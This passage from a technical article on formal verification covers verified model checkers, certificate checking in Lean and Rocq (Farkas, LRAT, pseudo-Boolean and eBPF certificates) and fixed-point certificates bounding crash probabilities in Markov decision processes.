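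Symbolic checking is still exponential in the worst case. In *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), the software engineer Andrew Helwer warns of "performance cliffs", where a small change to a formula turns a check of under a second into one that never finishes. Explicit search is more predictable because its running time depends directly on the number of states, and it is still used because any programmer can understand it. Helwer nevertheless regards it as technically obsolete since the mid-1990s, and reports that processor designers found the idea of using it laughable.

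That simplicity matters more for a checker that needs a soundness proof. The proof of `invCheck` takes about a dozen lines, whereas a symbolic checker has to include a verified solver or check the solver's certificates.

Helwer also argues that automated provers, which improved greatly in the summer of 2026, have weakened the case for explicit checking. Engineers used to accept perhaps 80 percent of the confidence of a proof for 20 percent of the effort, but now they can pay a company for a good chance of a full proof. This mostly helps proof by reflection, because the hard part of the invariant method is finding the invariant, and the kernel can check one suggested by a machine as easily as one suggested by a person.

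### Model checkers with a correctness proof

`invCheck` handles one kind of property. Two projects in the proof assistant Isabelle have verified much more general model checkers, and their measurements show roughly how much slower a verified checker is than an unverified one.

*A Fully Verified Executable LTL Model Checker* (Esparza, Lammich and colleagues, 2013) presents a checker for the temporal logic LTL. The checker takes a formula and a program whose variables are all Booleans. It builds an automaton that accepts every sequence violating the formula and combines it with the program. It then looks for a *lasso*, a path to an accepting state followed by a cycle back to that state. A lasso describes an infinite run that violates the formula. The main theorem is that the checker reports no lasso exactly when every run satisfies the formula, so it is sound and complete.

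They first wrote the algorithm as about 250 lines of abstract code that works on mathematical sets, and proved that version correct. They then replaced the sets with efficient data structures, proved that the results still matched, and used Isabelle to generate 4,900 lines of code in the language ML. The development took about 16,000 lines, in addition to 40,000 lines of existing libraries. Replacing the sets was essential because, at 100,000 states, a version that stored them as lists was almost a thousand times slower.

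On three standard benchmarks, the verified checker took 7 to 26 times as long as SPIN, a well-known unverified checker written in C. The largest model it completed had 2.3 million states in its encoding and took about two minutes, compared with under 5 seconds for SPIN. On the next size up, SPIN explored 15 million states in 91 seconds, while the verified checker ran out of memory.

Verification explains only part of this gap. The verified tool's translation produced up to about 14 times as many states for the same model, and on one benchmark the tool explored about three times as many states per second as SPIN. But Esparza and colleagues had turned off SPIN's optimisations, so the gap in everyday use would be larger.

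*Verified Model Checking of Timed Automata* (Wimmer and Lammich, 2018) did the same for models with clocks. Its tool, now called Munta, reads models prepared for Uppaal, the leading unverified tool. Clock readings are real numbers, so Munta groups them into *zones*, sets of readings described by bounds on each clock and on the difference between each pair of clocks. There can still be infinitely many zones, so the search enlarges them in a way that leaves only finitely many. This step is easy to get wrong, and earlier tools used an unsound version of it for years before anyone noticed.

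Uppaal explored 4 to 69 times as many states per second as Munta, depending on the model and on Uppaal's settings. The largest ratios came from small models that Uppaal finished in a fraction of a second. Munta's largest completed search covered 697,612 states in 486 seconds. On the same model, Uppaal took 43 seconds with one setting and 1.5 seconds with another, partly because it needed to explore fewer states.

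Both teams presented their checkers as reference implementations for testing faster tools, and both checkers are fast enough for that but less suitable for large models. Wimmer and von Mutius (2020) acknowledged that Munta could not handle realistic benchmarks within reasonable time and memory, and turned to checking certificates from unverified tools instead.

Like the verified Presburger procedure, both checkers run as compiled code, so Isabelle's code generator and the ML compiler belong to the trusted base.

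### Veil and LeanLTL

The most developed Lean tool for such models is Veil, a library for describing transition systems and verifying them in several ways. *Lessons from Building an Auto-Active Verifier in Lean* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a protocol in which computers arranged in a ring elect a leader. Each computer sends its number to the next one, which passes on numbers larger than its own and discards smaller ones. A computer that receives its own number becomes the leader. The safety property is that there is never more than one leader.

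As with the tank, this property is not inductive by itself. The model adds three clauses: a leader has the largest number, only the largest number can return to its owner, and no number gets past a computer with a larger one. The command `#check_invariants` then uses an external solver to check whether every action preserves every clause. If a check fails, Veil displays a counterexample to induction, which helps the user find the missing clause. The user can also prove any of these conditions by hand with Lean's tactics.

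The invariant covers rings of every size, because the model assumes only that the numbers have an order and the computers form a ring. Veil's explicit search, `#model_check`, works only on a ring of fixed size. Sergey therefore recommends explicit search for finding bugs quickly, not for proving the general claim. Sergey estimates that model checking a protocol takes a day or two, while an interactive proof takes months.

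Veil can have Lean's kernel recheck the solver's proofs so that users don't have to trust the solver, but rechecking makes Veil three to five times slower. Even without rechecking, Pîrlea and colleagues report that Veil is more than ten times slower than Ivy, a similar tool outside a proof assistant. The difference is smaller when the solver accounts for most of the running time. Veil's largest case study takes 160 seconds, compared with 50 in Ivy.

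Lean's *Veil* page adds that the model the search executes and the model the solver reasons about are provably the same system. Sergey illustrates what can go wrong without this guarantee with an earlier verification of the Rabia protocol, in which researchers checked one invariant in Ivy and copied it into Rocq as an axiom for the proof of another. The copy did not match the original, and nobody noticed until Veil's developers redid both proofs in one system.

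Veil 2.0, the current version, can also check temporal properties and search for invariants automatically. *Multi-Modal Verification of Transition Systems* (Pîrlea, 2026) presents Lace, a parallel explicit-state checker for Veil models with its own correctness proof, and describes its speed as highly competitive with TLC's. Lace is sound and complete if no two states share a hash, a short number computed from each state to recognise it later. If two did, the search could treat the second as already visited and miss a bad state reachable only through it. With random 64-bit hashes, the chance of at least one collision among a billion states is about 3 percent. That risk is acceptable for finding bugs, but a theorem that the model is safe would have to include the assumption that no hashes collide.

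LeanLTL, by Vin and Miller (2025), is a library for stating and proving temporal properties, not a model checker. Its formulas can contain any Lean expression, including arithmetic. In one example, a number starts at 5 and is squared at every step, and a short induction proves that it never falls below 5. No search could visit all its values. A larger example models two traffic lights and proves that exactly one is green at any time and that each turns green infinitely often. The user writes these proofs with tactics. Vin and Miller leave integrating decision procedures to future work, so LeanLTL does not yet offer proof by reflection for finite models.

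### How a faulty model can pass

A checker can be correct and still accept a useless model. Three mistakes are particularly easy to make, and each has a simple test.

**The model has no transitions.** If no step satisfies the designer's condition, the tank stays at level 6 forever and is trivially safe. Adding `!(next s).isEmpty` to the conditions that `invCheck` imposes on each state of `J` catches this by requiring every state in the invariant to have a successor. Esparza and colleagues avoid the problem because their programs always have a next state by construction. Wimmer and Lammich's theorem assumes that the model never gets stuck, but their tool does not check this.

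A model in which every step leaves the state unchanged would pass that test, so it is also worth proving that the model can do something it should. For example, the demands 1, 0, 0, 0 should bring the tank to level 11. In Veil, the command `sat trace` does this kind of check. For the ring protocol, it confirms that some sequence of four actions elects a leader.

**No state satisfies the initial condition.** Suppose the tank had a capacity of 20 and started at level 15, and the designer then reduced the capacity to 12 without changing the starting level. In the SSReflect version, no state has level 15, so there are no runs and every safety property holds. In Lean, `invCheck next bad [] []` returns true for any model. The test is to prove that an initial state exists, by proving `[exists s, init s]` in SSReflect or that the list of initial states is not empty in Lean.

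Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. Vin and Miller's traffic-light theorem applies to every run that satisfies a list of assumptions about lights and queues. If no run satisfied them all, the theorem would be true but worthless. Constructing one run that satisfies them all rules this out.

**Clipping can hide an overflow.** The tank model caps the level at 12, which is harmless only because level 12 counts as bad. If the designer had defined overflow as "level greater than 12", no state would count as an overflow, even with the pump always on. Similarly, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so a test for a negative level never succeeds. The traffic-light model computes queue lengths with this kind of subtraction, so more cars can leave than were waiting unless another assumption limits departures.

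The test calculates each new level with ordinary integers and compares it with the clipped level. For all 45 transitions in the tank's invariant, the unclipped level is between 2 and 11, so clipping never takes effect.

A more general test is to break the model deliberately and confirm that the checker rejects it. *Formal verification and trace evidence*, the documentation of a software project, describes an automatic check that requires four broken versions of a model to fail in the expected ways. The tank's controller turns on the pump when the level is at or below a threshold, which the designer can change. With a threshold of 6 instead of 5, three steps without demand fill the tank. With a threshold of 3, three steps with a demand of 2 empty it. If the checker accepted either version, the model or the definition of a bad state would be wrong. A threshold of 4 is also safe, so the checker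 should accept it.

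## Checking certificates found by untrusted solvers

An inductive invariant is one kind of *certificate*, meaning data that makes a claim easy to check. Whatever finds the certificate need not be correct. It can be a fast solver full of heuristics, an AI system or a lucky guess, because a small checker with a soundness proof examines the result. In Lean, the soundness theorem for such a checker has this form:

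```
theorem check_sound (a : Claim) (w : Cert) :
    check a w = true → Holds a
```

The certificate `w` appears only in the hypothesis. The theorem holds for every `w`, so a faulty or malicious solver can at worst supply a certificate that the checker rejects.

Since `check` always terminates, whether a given certificate proves a given claim is decidable, even if the claims belong to an undecidable family. For example, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution, but a solution is a certificate that anyone can check by arithmetic. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 in positive integers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Finding it by trying each y in turn would take over 200 million attempts, while checking it takes three multiplications.

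A failed search proves nothing about the claim. The solver may have run out of time, or its method may miss certificates that exist. The claim may also be true without having any certificate that the checker accepts. In some undecidable families, every true claim has a certificate. For example, a solution certifies that an equation is solvable. But no sound checker for unsolvability can accept a certificate for every unsolvable equation in such a family. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any equation is solvable by trying all possible certificates until one of the two checkers accepted.

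### Linear inequalities

Suppose that x + y ≤ 3 and x − y ≤ 1. To prove that x is less than 3, assume the opposite, x ≥ 3, and look for a contradiction. The certificate consists of one multiplier for each inequality:

| Inequality | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ 3 | 1 | x + y ≤ 3 |
| x − y ≤ 1 | 1 | x − y ≤ 1 |
| −x ≤ −3 | 2 | −2x ≤ −6 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −2 |

A true inequality stays true when multiplied by a non-negative number, and adding two true inequalities gives another true one. If some x and y satisfied all three inequalities, then 0 ≤ −2 would be true. By Farkas' lemma, every finite system of linear inequalities without a real solution has non-negative multipliers that produce such a contradiction, so a checker for these *Farkas certificates* can be complete as well as sound.

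A Lean checker for two variables fits in a few lines:

```
structure Ineq where        -- stands for a * x + b * y ≤ c
  (a b c : Int)

def Ineq.Holds (i : Ineq) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  i.a * x + i.b * y ≤ i.c

def combine : List Nat → List Ineq → Ineq
  | m :: ms, i :: rest =>
      let r := combine ms rest
      ⟨m * i.a + r.a, m * i.b + r.b, m * i.c + r.c⟩
  | _, _ => ⟨0, 0, 0⟩

def farkas (sys : List Ineq) (ms : List Nat) : Bool :=
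  let r := combine ms sys
  r.a == 0 && r.b == 0 && decide (r.c < 0)

theorem farkas_sound {sys : List Ineq} {ms : List Nat}
    (h : farkas sys ms = true) (x y : Int) :
    ¬ ∀ i ∈ sys, i.Holds x y
```

The proof, by induction on the list, shows that any x and y satisfying the system also satisfy the combined inequality. For the example, `sys` is `[⟨1, 1, 3⟩, ⟨1, -1, 1⟩, ⟨-1, 0, -3⟩]` and `ms` is `[1, 1, 2]`. The multipliers have type `Nat`, so the checker doesn't have to test that they are nonnegative.

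Rocq's `lra` tactic for linear arithmetic works in the same way. As the Rocq Prover manual explains, the tactic reifies the goal as a formula `ff` and calls an unverified search program, which returns the multipliers as a witness `wit`. The finished proof has this core:

```
QTautoChecker_sound ff wit
  (eq_refl <: QTautoChecker ff wit = true)
```

The proof is a soundness theorem applied to a reflexivity proof, which Rocq checks with its bytecode machine. The search program does not appear in the proof.

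Farkas certificates are not enough for integers. The equation 2x = 1 has no integer solution, but it has the real solution 1/2, so no multipliers can refute it. Rocq's `lia` tactic also uses *cutting planes*, which round a bound to the next integer. This equation implies x ≥ 1/2 and x ≤ 1/2, which for an integer means x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0, and adding these gives a contradiction. For polynomial inequalities, `psatz` relies on an external optimiser that computes with approximate numbers, and according to the manual it might miss a refutation.

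A single certificate can cover infinitely many states. In the tank, if the pump is off, the level ℓ is at least 6 and the demand d is at most 2, the next level is at least 4. The negation of this conclusion is ℓ − d ≤ 3. Adding it to −ℓ ≤ −6 and d ≤ 2, each with multiplier 1, gives 0 ≤ −1. This refutation works for every level of 6 or more, so it applies to a tank of any capacity.

### Clauses and LRAT certificates

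Many finite problems translate into formulas about true-or-false variables. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses and looks for values of the variables that make every clause true. If it finds such values, they are a certificate that anyone can check. If none exist, the solver needs another way to prove that.

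Modern solvers record the clauses they learn during the search, ending with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A checker has to confirm each learned clause. In the older DRAT format, it must find the earlier clauses that justify the new one, and a single step may involve thousands of them. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced the LRAT format, which adds the numbers of those clauses as hints, so the checker no longer has to search for them.

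Take these four clauses about two variables:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

In LRAT, a and b become 1 and 2, and a minus sign means "not". A refutation needs two lines:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which consists of the literal a, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. To check it, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so a must be true. The next line adds the empty clause. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and clause 4 is false. The original four clauses therefore have no solution.

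LRAT also allows steps that add a clause not implied by earlier clauses, if this cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers use these steps to exploit symmetry, for example to assume that the first of several interchangeable tanks is the fullest. Other steps delete clauses that are no longer needed, which saves memory.

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wrote verified checkers in Coq and ACL2. An existing, unverified program produced the hints from DRAT files. They did not have to prove anything about that program, because the Coq soundness theorem holds wherever the hints come from.

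### How bv_decide works

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic uses LRAT to prove statements about Booleans and fixed-width binary numbers. The following example is one group of transitions from the tank's invariant, with the level and demand as 8-bit numbers:

```
import Std.Tactic.BVDecide

example (l d : BitVec 8)
    (h1 : 6 ≤ l) (h2 : l ≤ 11) (h3 : d ≤ 2) :
    4 ≤ l - d ∧ l - d ≤ 11 := by
  bv_decide
```

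According to the tactic's documentation by Lean, it proves such a goal in these steps:

1. It assumes that the goal is false, so that the task is to derive a contradiction, and simplifies the assumptions.
2. It reifies them as a single expression. The goal follows if no values of the variables make this expression true.
3. A verified translation called *bit-blasting* turns the expression into a circuit of "and" gates and negations. Each 8-bit number becomes eight Boolean variables, and subtraction becomes a circuit that handles one bit at a time.
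4. The tactic turns the circuit into clauses. A gate g with inputs a and b, for example, becomes "not g or a", "not g or b" and "g or not a or not b".
5. CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that comes with Lean, searches for a solution. If it finds one, the tactic stops and displays it as a counterexample. Otherwise, CaDiCaL returns an LRAT certificate.
6. Lean runs its LRAT checker on the clauses and the certificate. The checker's soundness theorem establishes that the clauses have no solution, and the correctness theorems for the earlier steps turn this into a proof of the goal.

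Lean runs the checker as compiled code, so the theorem depends on an axiom, as with `native_decide`. The solver does not have to be trusted. The related tactic `bv_check` reads a stored certificate, so other users can check the proof without a SAT solver.

The claim is false without the hypothesis `h1`. For example, if the level is 0 and the demand is 1, 8-bit subtraction wraps round to 255 instead of stopping at 0. The designer has to choose the arithmetic that matches the real device.

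A counterexample from `bv_decide` can also be spurious, because the tactic replaces any term it does not support with a new variable. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) give an example with an unknown function g and an assumption that d equals "a or b". The terms g(d) and g(a or b) must then be equal, but `bv_decide` on its own treats them as unrelated and reports a counterexample that cannot occur. Since that release, users can call `bv_decide` from inside `grind`, which derives that the two terms are equal.

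### Certificates of many terabytes

LRAT certificates can be very large. Mathlib's older command `lrat_proof` turns every line of a certificate into a proof step for the kernel. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that this command ran out of memory on a 63 MB certificate. Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, used reflection to check the same certificate in about three seconds of processor time.

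The tool can check a certificate while the solver is still writing it, without storing the certificate, because the tool's soundness theorem holds for every stream of data, however garbled. On a 491 GB certificate, Lean needed only 3.67 GB of memory because the checker periodically reclaimed the space left by deleted clauses. Szeider damaged certificates and saved checker states in 13 ways, such as swapping two pieces or changing a digit, and Lean rejected all of them.

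One of the resulting theorems concerns arithmetic progressions, which are evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 7, 11. However one colours the numbers 1 to 312 red and blue, there are always three red or 18 blue numbers in arithmetic progression, and 312 is the smallest number for which this is true. The solver took 4,045 processor hours and produced 25.9 TB of certificates, which Lean checked in 1,087 hours. The theorem depends on 914,425 axioms from native evaluation, one for each run, but they all rely on the same compiler and checker, so the number is less worrying than it sounds.

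An even larger run, on a geometry problem about 30 points, checked 174 TB of certificates without a failure. But Szeider does not claim the final theorem, because the run used an earlier version of the tool whose axioms could contradict each other when combined. Even when every check succeeds, the results prove the theorem only if they can be combined consistently.

Checking with lrat-catcher took about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker outside Lean. That checker returns only a verdict, whereas lrat-catcher produces a theorem that other Lean proofs can use.

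### PBLean and pseudo-Boolean proofs

Some simple facts have no short proof by the usual clause reasoning. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with at most one in each. Haken proved in 1985 that its proofs by *resolution*, a basic method for deriving new clauses, must be exponentially long. The principle is easy to prove by counting, which *pseudo-Boolean* constraints support because they are linear inequalities over 0-1 variables.

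Three pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only two holes. To prove this, let xᵢ be 1 if pigeon i is in a given hole and 0 otherwise. No two pigeons may share the hole, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. Adding these inequalities and dividing by 2 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.5. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1 for each hole. Two holes therefore hold at most two pigeons, which contradicts the requirement that all three have a hole. The rounding step is the same cutting-plane rule that `lia` uses.

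*PBLEAN* (Szeider, 2026) presents a Lean checker for such proofs. The solver RoundingSat finds a refutation, and the program VeriPB breaks it into elementary steps. The checker, about 2,500 lines of Lean, replays these steps and returns true only if it reaches a constraint that no assignment can satisfy, such as one requiring a sum that is at most 3 to be at least 4. The soundness proof is by induction over the steps and uses 15 lemmas about operations such as addition and division.

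PBLean can also build an explicit proof term from these lemmas, which the kernel checks without native evaluation, so the two approaches can be compared on the same certificates. The test problems concern Paley graphs, whose vertices are the numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a suitable prime p. Two numbers are neighbours if their difference is a non-zero square modulo p. The task is to prove an upper bound on the size of an *independent set*, a set in which no two vertices are neighbours.

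| Size p | Lines in the proof | Explicit proof term | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 35 | 1.15 s | 0.80 s |
| 29 | 233 | 19.9 s | 0.93 s |
| 37 | 554 | Over 60 s | 1.3 s |
| 53 | 1,848 | Over 60 s | 3.5 s |
| 73 | 9,808 | Over 60 s | 20.6 s |
| 101 | 62,924 | Over 60 s | 200 s |

The explicit method exceeded its 60-second limit on every graph of size 37 or more. The difference is slight for the smallest graph, so a user who wants to avoid native evaluation can still use explicit terms there.

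CakePB, a verified checker outside Lean, took under a second on the largest case. Szeider attributes the roughly 200-fold difference to producing a theorem instead of a verdict. This is doubtful, because most of the time in the slower run apparently goes into running the checker, not into producing the theorem, and lrat-catcher produces theorems with much less overhead. A faster checker could probably close much of the gap.

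PBLean also uses `implemented_by` to replace its table of constraints with a faster array at run time. Szeider writes that this does not weaken the proof, but the array code is part of the trusted base, as is any unproved substitute of this kind.

### Verified encodings

A certificate proves that a list of constraints has no solution, but not that the constraints describe the right problem. Suppose the tank's controller had the unsafe threshold of 3, and a program encoding the tank as clauses left out the demand of 2. The real tank could still run dry, but the clauses would have no solution, so the solver could produce a valid certificate for an unsafe tank.

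PBLean addresses this problem with *verified encodings*, which have three parts:

- a function in Lean that translates a problem into constraints;
- a theorem that if the constraints have no solution, neither does the original problem;
- a final theorem that combines this result with the checked certificate.

For independent sets, the encoding has a variable xᵥ for each vertex v, equal to 1 if v is in the set. It requires that xᵤ + xᵥ ≤ 1 for every pair of neighbours u and v, and that the variables sum to at least k. Any independent set of size k or more gives a solution, so if there is no solution, no such set exists. The resulting theorem is stated only in terms of the graph and k. For the faulty tank encoding, the corresponding proof would fail, because a run with a demand of 2 would not give a solution to the clauses.

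Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) point out in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* that a safety proof requires the encoding only to ensure that every real counterexample gives a solution to the constraints. The encoding may over-approximate the problem by allowing solutions that match no counterexample, but the solver may then fail to refute the constraints.

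One application is the verification of multiplier circuits, which combines two kinds of certificate. A tool first replaces a complicated part of the circuit with a simpler one. A SAT solver then proves that the replacement doesn't change what the circuit computes, and an algebraic proof shows that the simplified circuit multiplies correctly. Separate checkers for the two certificates already existed, but if the SAT formula compared the wrong pair of circuits, both checkers could accept even though the original circuit was faulty.

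Kaufmann and Saccomani have Lean read the original circuit file and compute the SAT formula itself, so both certificates have to be about the same circuits. Lean checked each of the 192 benchmark circuits, which multiply 64-bit numbers, in under seven minutes. The final theorem still relies on a description of which inputs belong to which number, so a reader has to check that description.

These checks also needed native evaluation. For a circuit that multiplies two 1-bit numbers, kernel reduction took 6.1 seconds to check the algebraic certificate. For 2-bit numbers, it used more than 40 GB of memory and did not finish, whereas compiled code took at most 0.2 seconds.

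### Keel, a checker inside Linux

A certificate can also determine whether a computer runs a program. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, its kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Before running one, Linux analyses it to make sure it cannot, for example, write outside its memory.

This analysis rejects some safe programs because it tracks only a range of values for each quantity. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. If the first block has u bytes, the second starts at position u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. The analysis records only that the second block's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800. It therefore allows for a write that reaches byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

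BCF, a research extension of Linux, solves this with certificates. When the analysis fails, Linux records the condition under which the program would be unsafe, in this case that the second write goes past byte 800. A solver outside the operating system's core searches for a proof that this condition can never hold. That proof is the certificate, and a program inside Linux checks it. For the buffer, the certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes.

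BCF's checker is about 5,000 lines of C and has no correctness proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. In two types of step, the checker accepted any equation without checking it. Another rule simplified comparisons between products in a way that is valid for ordinary integers but not for fixed-width numbers. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, so the rule could derive a false equation. Cai and colleagues used this rule to forge a 13-step certificate that refutes any condition. Linux with BCF's checker accepted their forged certificates, which would allow an attacker to load unsafe programs.

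They had found the faulty rule when they tried and failed to prove it correct. Their replacement checker, Keel, has a correctness proof in Lean and rejects the forged certificates.

One version of Keel is an ordinary Lean function with a soundness theorem. The theorem's proof shows that every step of an accepted certificate follows from the unsafe condition. Since the last step is a contradiction, the condition can never hold. Linux cannot run Lean code in its kernel, so Keel also has a C version of about 6,600 lines. Cai and colleagues represented this C program as data in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. They also proved that it never accesses memory incorrectly, frees all the memory it allocates, and uses time and memory at most proportional to the size of its input. The last property prevents an attacker from stalling the computer with a small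 certificate that takes a great deal of time or memory to check.

The proof that the C version matches the Lean version takes 52,398 lines, and the proof of the time and memory limits takes another 12,863. Together they come to about ten lines of proof per line of C. The team wrote the proofs with the AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, whose output they did not have to trust because Lean checked it. New simplification rules take much less work to add, since Keel stores them as data and each needs only its own proof. Thirteen new rules took 633 lines altogether and required no changes to the C functions.

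Inside Linux, Keel is 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4 percent of certificates, mainly because it stores each expression only once and can compare two expressions by comparing their positions. In a test on 1,588 program files from real projects, Linux loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362 with either checker. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker rejected.

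Unlike PBLean, Keel produces no theorem about the program it checks. Linux needs only a yes-or-no answer, and the correctness of that answer depends on the C compiler and on a 268-line program that prints the C code from its representation in Lean. Linux's analysis also remains in the trusted base, because it generates the condition that the certificate refutes. If the analysis generated the wrong condition, Linux could load an unsafe program even though Keel had checked the certificate correctly.

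## Probability bounds on harm in Markov decision processes

In many systems, unlike the tank, every action carries some risk, so bad states cannot be ruled out. Safety properties for these systems instead limit the probability of reaching a bad state. Proof by reflection can prove these limits too, using a certificate that gives one fraction for each state.

### The largest probability of a crash

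A finite *Markov decision process* (MDP) has finitely many states and, for each state, a non-empty finite set of actions. For each state s and action a, it gives the probability P(s, a, t) that the next state is t, and these probabilities sum to 1 over t. A *policy* chooses the action at every step and may use the whole history. Each policy determines the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s, and pₘₐₓ(s) denotes the largest such probability over all policies.

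An upper bound on pₘₐₓ holds for every controller that chooses among the listed actions, even one that nobody has inspected. It also holds for controllers that see only part of the state, since a fully informed policy can do anything they can. The exact maximum for these partially informed controllers is uncomputable in general, but the bound does not require it.

The example for this section has four states, of which only "crash" is bad:

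| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| ok | slow | warn with probability 0.1, otherwise done |
| ok | fast | warn with probability 0.2, otherwise done |
| warn | stop | crash with probability 0.05, otherwise done |
| warn | continue | crash with probability 0.1, otherwise ok |

The states "crash" and "done" lead only to themselves. In a finite MDP, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state reaches the maximum, so only four policies matter here. Starting from "ok", they crash with these probabilities:

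| | Stop | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1/200 | 1/91 |
| Fast | 1/100 | 1/41 |

The maximum is therefore 1/41, or about 0.0244. Comparing all policies quickly becomes impractical, since 30 states with two actions each give over a billion policies.

### Why a solver's answer is not a proof

Solvers usually compute pₘₐₓ by *value iteration*, which repeatedly applies the *Bellman update* to a vector x with one number per state:

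B(x)(s) = 1 if s is bad

B(x)(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) otherwise

The vector starts with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others. After n updates, it contains each state's largest probability of reaching a bad state within n steps. Solvers commonly stop when an update changes no entry by more than, say, one in a million. But the result may then be arbitrarily far from the true probability, as Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*.

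Suppose that at each step a machine crashes with probability one in ten million, shuts down safely with the same probability, and otherwise keeps running. It eventually crashes with probability 1/2. An iterative solver that starts its estimate of this probability at 0, and stops when an update changes the estimate by less than one in a million, will stop after the first update and report 0.0000001. If it tests the relative change against the same threshold instead, it stops at about 0.08, which is still far too low.

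Researchers have developed sound replacements for this stopping rule, but Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for one of them has an omission that shows up in only one of 78 benchmark models. Most solvers also use floating-point numbers, and a rounding error can change the answer to whether a risk is below its limit.

### A certificate for an upper bound

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a certificate that avoids these problems. The certificate is a vector x of probabilities such that one Bellman update raises none of its entries, written B(x) ≤ x. Any such x satisfies pₘₐₓ(s) ≤ x(s) for every state s.

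The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which concerns a *complete lattice*, an ordered set in which every subset has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Vectors of probabilities form one when compared entry by entry. The update B is also *monotone*: raising entries of x never lowers an entry of B(x), because the probabilities it multiplies by are not negative. The theorem states that a monotone function on a complete lattice has a least fixed point, and that this is the greatest lower bound u of all vectors x with B(x) ≤ x. The argument is short:

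1. For every such x, u ≤ x. Since B is monotone, B(u) ≤ B(x) ≤ x.
2. So B(u) is also a lower bound of these vectors. Since u is the greatest one, B(u) ≤ u.
3. Applying B to both sides gives B(B(u)) ≤ B(u), so B(u) is itself one of these vectors, and u ≤ B(u).
4. Therefore B(u) = u. Every other fixed point also satisfies the condition, so u is the least.

It remains to show that pₘₐₓ is this least fixed point. It is a fixed point because the worst policy takes the worst first action and then continues in the worst way. No fixed point is smaller, because value iteration starts below every fixed point, never rises above any of them, and converges to pₘₐₓ. Any x that passes the check is therefore at least pₘₐₓ.

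This certificate generalises the inductive invariant. If x is 0 on a set J of states and 1 elsewhere, then B(x) ≤ x holds exactly when J contains no bad state and no step leaves J.

In the crash example, take ok = 1/40, warn = 1/8, crash = 1 and done = 0. The check has one comparison for each action:

| Action | Value after the update | Entry in x | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 | 0.025 | Yes |
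| fast | 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 | 0.025 | Yes |
| stop | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.125 | Yes |
| continue | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.1225 | 0.125 | Yes |

The entries for "crash" and "done" do not change, so no policy crashes from "ok" with probability above 1/40. This bound is slightly higher than the true maximum of 1/41.

With ok = 1/50 and warn = 1/10, the check fails at "continue" because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, which exceeds 0.1. The proposed bound for ok is false, since 1/50 is less than the true value, 1/41. A vector can also fail when all its bounds are true. With warn = 1/2 and ok = 1/40, both bounds are above the true values, but the check fails at "fast" because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which exceeds 0.025.

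Since each comparison is a linear inequality in the entries of x, a linear programming solver can find a certificate. A checker for this example fits in a few lines of Lean. Lean's `decide` gets stuck on division of fractions, so the code uses whole numbers, with probabilities in twentieths and the entries of x in units of 1/k:

```
inductive St | ok | warn | crash | done

def acts : St → List (List (Nat × St))
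  | .ok    => [[(2, .warn), (18, .done)], [(4, .warn), (16, .done)]]
  | .warn  => [[(1, .crash), (19, .done)], [(2, .crash), (18, .ok)]]
  | .crash => [[(20, .crash)]]
  | .done  => [[(20, .done)]]

def upper (k : Nat) (x : St → Nat) : Bool :=
  decide (k ≤ x .crash) &&
  [St.ok, St.warn, St.done].all fun s => (acts s).all fun a =>
    (a.map (·.1)).sum == 20 &&
    decide ((a.map fun (p, t) => p * x t).sum ≤ 20 * x s)

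def cert : St → Nat
  | .ok => 1 | .warn => 5 | .crash => 40 | .done => 0

example : upper 40 cert = true := by decide
```

The checker tests that the numbers for each action sum to 20, because otherwise a model that left out an outcome could pass with a bound that is too low. Proving the soundness theorem takes much more work than writing the checker, because the proof requires defining probabilities over infinite runs.

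### Lower bounds need a ranking function

A lower bound on pₘₐₓ shows how tight the upper bound is, or proves that some policy exceeds the permitted risk. The reverse condition, x ≤ B(x), is not enough to establish a lower bound, because by the same theorem it only puts x at or below the *greatest* fixed point, and pₘₐₓ is the least. For example, the vector with 1 in every entry is always a fixed point, so it satisfies the reverse condition, but it wrongly implies that a crash is certain even from "done". The entry for "done" depends only on itself, so the condition allows it to be 1 although the true probability is 0.

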